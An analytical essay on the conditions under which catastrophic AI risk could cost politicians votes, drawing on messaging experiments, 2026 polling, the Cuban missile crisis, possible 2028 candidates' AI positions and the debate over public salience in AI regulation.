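Catastrophic AI risk can cost politicians votes only if enough voters consider it a high priority and still have it in mind at election time. Candidates must also differ on it in a way voters can see, and other politicians must believe that someone lost because of it. In late 2026 the issue's low priority was the largest obstacle, but even a large rise in priority would change few election results if rival candidates held similar positions. Some people who want AI safety rules doubt that an electoral threat would produce good ones.

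### More voters must rank AI risk high

Politicians can try to make voters care more about AI by talking about it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults: 3,979 in the United States, 3,738 in Italy and 3,701 in Germany. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three invented political statements about the economic effects of AI and automation, or none.

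The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether people would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

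Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

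Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI changes policy preferences but makes people less willing to act, which gives politicians a reason to avoid the subject. That conclusion is too broad for campaigners who warn about AI. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention, and although it did not make people more willing to act, it did not significantly reduce signing either.

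The effects on policy preferences were also brief. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed. But the study tested only one short text, so repeated warnings over a long campaign could still have a lasting effect.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did, perhaps partly because the link came at the end of the survey. A legislator who saw only the signatures would have had little idea how many people wanted action.

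Because these statements were about jobs and the economy, the experiment provides little evidence about warnings of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compared the two kinds of message directly. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

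Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second-to-last of the six themes in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

This format ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would make a person act. A message that most people find unconvincing could still strongly affect the few people needed to form an issue public. The high score for jobs may also overstate the issue's political value. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

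Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These messages also concern AI risk, because an AI system could cause catastrophic harm by helping someone build such a weapon. Warnings of catastrophe may work better when they name a weapon people already fear than when they describe extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised these scores.

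They give three reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage little with dangers they haven't experienced. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine in 1983 because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That could help explain why nuclear war ranked higher in the 1980s than AI does now. They also say the film *The Day After* mobilised the public, but polls from 1983 show that it hardly changed the public's priorities.

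### Whether concern about jobs or data centers carries over

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms would draw more attention to AI as a whole and so create demand for rules against its worst risks. Their survey did not test this, and the 2026 midterms give little support for it, because the backlash against data centers mostly led politicians to act on local costs.

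The three-country experiment suggests that worry about AI does not make people favor any particular remedy. The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to intervene, but support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Politicians whose voters want action on AI would therefore have a lot of freedom to choose the policy.

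Jobs may also be a weaker election issue than the polls imply. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, showed people in ten countries excerpts from speeches in which candidates promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. People supported protection from technology less than protection from the other threats, although the promises did appeal to workers who felt vulnerable to technology. *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, a US study by Heinrich and Witko, found that after allowing for party, people who prioritised jobs or the economy did not necessarily favour a different candidate, however aware they were that automation threatened their own work.

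One possible reason AI risk does not cost politicians votes is that voters have nobody obvious to blame. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring is a powerful political issue because, unlike automation, it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. Voters could come to blame AI companies, but many people do not yet know who runs them. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 65% of people were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are better known, and more than half the public views each of them unfavourably. A candidate could probably win more votes by attacking Musk and Zuckerberg than by explaining safety tests.

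Concern about everyday harms from AI is most likely to carry over to catastrophic risk where a single law would address both. For instance, if developers needed a certificate before releasing a model, inspectors could check both how its chatbot treats children and whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers could test whether concern carries over by showing half of a sample a message about jobs or children, then asking everyone to choose between retraining, limits on data centers and safety tests for advanced models. If the message made more people choose safety tests, that would be evidence that everyday concerns can build support for rules against catastrophe.

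### Attention must last until an election

Even the most dangerous nuclear confrontation of the Cold War held the public's attention for less than a year. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) tracks answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question before and after October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

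| Date | Named Cuba as the top problem |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | Less than 2% |
| Late September 1962 | 24% |
| October 19–24, 1962 | 25% |
| November 1962, just after the settlement | 31% |
| Through March 1963 | Above 20% |
| September 1963 | 3% |

The figures for Cuba understate the concern at its height. In November another 21% named the Cold War or the threat of war in general, and foreign affairs as a whole had risen to 72% from 35% in August.

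The midterm elections fell on November 6, nine days after the settlement, when attention was near its peak. If they had been held the following September, few voters would have been thinking about Cuba. If an AI disaster in January 2028 followed the same path, it would still be prominent during the spring primaries but would have almost disappeared from the polls by the general election in November.

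A crisis can also help the politicians in charge. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61% in mid-October 1962 to between 74% and 76% over the following months. When asked in November what they liked best and worst about his record, 59% of people mentioned foreign policy successes and 14% mentioned failures. A president who appeared to have contained an AI disaster might gain in the same way, even if weak regulation had helped cause it.

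Attention to Cuba faded partly because the danger seemed to have passed. The share of Americans who expected a world war within five years fell from 53% in September 1961 to 24% in April 1963. Concern about AI may last longer, because companies keep releasing more capable models and no single agreement is likely to make people feel that the danger is over. Fear of nuclear war in the 1980s also lasted much longer than concern about Cuba, staying prominent in Gallup's surveys for about four years.

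So far, though, alarm about AI has not steadily turned people against it. Navigator Research found that opinion of AI improved between September and early October 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation and warnings from several AI leaders. It went from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable. Some of this change could be chance, and people can view AI favourably and still consider it an important issue. But 83% of people were still hearing news about AI, so opinion of it can evidently improve even during heavy coverage.

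Organised groups that track votes in Congress can make lasting public attention less necessary, because they can remind their supporters before the election.

### Candidates must differ where voters can see it

A party owns an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle it. Neither party clearly owned AI in autumn 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September in which Republicans led 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Democrats led 42% to 29%.

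Both polls make opinion look firmer than it was. Navigator Research found Democrats ahead on AI by 32% to 23%, but 44% of people trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. The Democratic lead could still grow if Republicans keep resisting regulation. In the weeks before the survey, Trump had argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and 52% of people disapproved of how he was handling AI.

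Quinnipiac University found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In 1982 a majority said they were more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed the nuclear freeze, yet Reagan, who opposed it, won in 1984 with the votes of many freeze supporters. "Guardrails" is also a vaguer word than "freeze", so almost any candidate can claim to support them.

Voters can more easily tell candidates apart when they differ on a recorded vote or a specific pledge. A bill that prohibited companies from releasing advanced models without independent certification would force members of Congress to choose a side. Party leaders might try to protect members from that choice by offering a weaker alternative, as Reagan's allies did with the nuclear freeze. Campaigners could respond by asking candidates in advance how they would vote on both the bill and the substitute.

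The 2028 presidential race may offer clearer choices, since no incumbent will be running. Democrats are already trying out hostility to AI as a campaign theme, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Democrats' positions changed quickly in late summer 2026.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders called on AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they agreed. None endorsed his proposal, and about half did not respond. Others talked about data centers and energy costs. Former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel came closest to criticising Sanders, asking what would happen after a pause.

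Coxon resigned on September 8. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that within a day at least 22 elected politicians, all but three of them Democrats, had responded by calling for regulation. Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had not answered the question in August, but both took public positions within a week of the resignation.

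Republican Vice President JD Vance has long opposed heavy regulation. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes him as worried that rules would help China and protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors. The table combines these three accounts.

| Possible candidate | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| JD Vance (Republican) | Opposes heavy regulation; said AI executives' requests for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse" |
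| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Wants a federal AI agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models |
| Pete Buttigieg (Democrat) | Says AI threatens humanity; wants federal regulation like that for nuclear energy or aviation |
| Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Wants regulation that lets research continue safely |
| JB Pritzker (Democrat) | Wants immediate action from industry and Washington; revoked tax breaks for data centers |
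| Gavin Newsom (Democrat) | Signed two state bills on AI safeguards; wants federal regulation |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Supports a pause on data centers |

The Democrats' quick response suggests they saw some political value in talking about AI risk, or some danger in staying silent. But most of them moved in the same direction, so Democratic primary voters have less to choose between. Khanna's criminal penalties are specific enough for a rival to reject, unlike a general call for federal regulation.

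Vance gives Democrats a clearer opponent, though he could change his position on at least part of the issue. He distrusts large technology companies, and the progressive pollster Adam Carlson told Otterbein and Thompson that Democrats would regret it if Vance endorsed a data center moratorium before most of them did. If he endorsed one while still opposing safety rules, many voters might no longer see much difference between the parties on AI.

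The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that both nominees will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the real choice will come in the primaries. A commenter replies that AI ranks too low among voters' priorities to decide many primary votes. A small group does count for more in a primary, though. Under the turnout assumptions used earlier, a group that makes up 3% of general-election voters, split evenly between the parties, would make up 4.5% of each primary's voters.

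That could help a candidate in a crowded field, but it is unlikely to win a nomination. Alan Cranston's 1984 campaign against the arms race failed early, even though voters ranked nuclear war far higher then than they rank AI now.

Voters worried about catastrophe may also find it hard to tell which candidate shares their concern. Another commenter on the post notes that Ocasio-Cortez proposes some of the strictest limits on the industry but talks about AI as a bubble and a form of corporate power. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia has pressed for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, a narrower policy aimed directly at AI-assisted biological weapons.

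### A politician must be seen to lose

In the invented example used earlier, 3% of voters chose on the issue and moved the margin by 1.1 points. If 10% voted on AI risk and nothing else changed, the effect would be

2 × 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The table changes one term at a time from that starting point.

| Term | Starting value | Effect on the margin if lower | Effect on the margin if higher |
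|---|---|---|---|
| Share who vote on AI risk | 10% | 0.4 points at 1% | 7.2 points at 20% |
| Share of them who see a difference between the candidates | 60% | 0.6 points at 10% | 5.4 points at 90% |
| Their net lean towards the candidate who backs safety rules | 60 points | 1.2 points at 20 | 4.8 points at 80 |
| Share who would otherwise have voted for the other candidate | 50% | 1.4 points at 20% | 5.0 points at 70% |

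The terms multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But priority, the share who vote on AI risk, has the most room to grow. If it is now about 1%, it could grow tenfold, while none of the last three terms can more than double before reaching its maximum.

The factor candidates can most easily reduce is the share of voters who see a difference between them on AI risk. If 10% of voters chose on AI risk but only a tenth of them saw a difference, the margin would move by 0.6 points. It could move by 1.1 points if only 3% chose on the issue but most of them saw a difference. An advocacy campaign that tripled the issue's priority could therefore have less influence than before if it pressured both candidates into making the same vague promise, although the promise itself might have some value.

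Party loyalty could also limit the effect. If Democrats became the party of AI regulation, more voters would see a difference between the parties, but more of the people who cared about the issue would already be Democrats. If the share who saw a difference rose from 60% to 90% while the share who would otherwise have voted for the other candidate fell from 50% to 20%, the effect would drop from 3.6 points to about 2.2.

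A shift of 3.6 points would defeat only politicians in close races, and their colleagues would take those defeats as a warning only if they believed AI was the reason. The Republican losses of 2026 were poor warnings because the national swing could easily explain them. A defeat would be more convincing if an incumbent lost a primary to a challenger who campaigned mainly against the incumbent's vote on an AI bill. Colleagues could not blame the national mood or the party label, and they would know what kind of vote to avoid.

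A general-election defeat could also worry politicians if an incumbent who had voted against an AI safety bill lost in a good year for his party, while members from similar districts who had voted for it survived. One or two such cases might be enough, since politicians don't wait for a statistical analysis before deciding that a vote is risky.

### Whether an electoral threat would produce the right policies

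Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that advocates of regulation should be wary of the public attention they want. He expects that once voters care strongly about AI, policy will follow their broader moods rather than the actual risks. People may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes and fail to notice benefits that are spread thinly across the economy. The gravest dangers, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, may give little visible warning.

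Politicians also attach new issues to causes they already champion. Sanders, for example, had long campaigned against corporate power, so he opposed AI companies on the same grounds. Leicht thinks the data center bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is a bad idea, poorly executed, with almost no chance of passing.

He accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution if AI destroys many jobs. Pressure can also block a proposal when its opponents agree on little else, as when a mixed coalition defeated attempts to stop states from regulating AI. But he thinks rules for the most advanced models require precision, and that a badly designed law could be worse than none. For instance, heavy restrictions on releasing models might lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He would rather experts on both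 sides compromise before the issue becomes prominent.

The midterms support part of this argument, because anger about data centers did little to produce rules on dangerous models. The freeze movement is a partial counterexample, since it never won a freeze but helped push Reagan towards arms-control offers. Campaigners may be able to press for action while officials design the policy.

One objection to avoiding public attention is that it keeps voters out of an important decision. Leicht shares this worry but answers that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards. Another objection is that AI companies will spend heavily to prevent any regulation unless the public forces them to accept it. Leicht replies that companies have good reason to compromise now, because voters may later demand something much harsher. His preferred approach therefore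 depends on the electoral threat he wants to delay.

Others think experts should speak more openly. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people are ready to hear blunt warnings and that many in AI policy are too timid. It criticises the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California safety bill, for not being more explicit about extinction. Its main evidence is the favourable response to a book about the danger, whose readers were probably more interested in the subject than most people. That response can be genuine even though extinction messages did badly in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, because a warning that leaves most voters unmoved may still persuade a senator or a senior official.

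The political scientist Pepper Culpepper wrote a book about what happens when voters aren't paying attention. Its main finding is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper, 2012, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). He calls bargaining over issues that most voters ignore "quiet politics". According to the review *Quiet politics* (2011), business managers do well in it because they can afford strong lobbying and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise.

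A separate study of more than 2,000 issues had a similar result. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith found in that study that the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's largest lobbying organisations, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. If AI regulation follows this pattern, keeping it out of public view would mostly help the companies that lawmakers want to regulate.

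However, quiet politics does not always favour business. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) notes that powerful Danish unions use it too, and that deference to business experts is easier to challenge when companies disagree among themselves. AI companies do disagree, and in 2026 they and their executives funded rival political groups. Lawmakers can also get technical advice from researchers who favour strict rules, not only from people in the industry who oppose regulation.

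California passed an AI safety law without any sign that AI risk was deciding elections. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a weaker successor, SB 53, the following year. According to a commenter on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, SB 53's main provisions require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and cap penalties at $1 million per violation. That is a small sum to a leading AI company, and legislators who feared angry voters might have insisted on more.

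Culpepper sees public attention as the main way for groups with less money to beat business, but he describes today's populist politics as loud and short on content. Attention also checks politicians best when voters get their news from similar sources, and many people now distrust the mainstream media. An electoral threat over AI could therefore weaken the companies' influence without making it clear to lawmakers what voters want instead.

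A president could act without a public movement or a new law. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that a concerned president could slow AI development using existing executive powers. A president's personal conviction can matter, as Reagan's did in his second term. But the public would first have to elect such a president, probably for other reasons, and the next president could reverse the policy.
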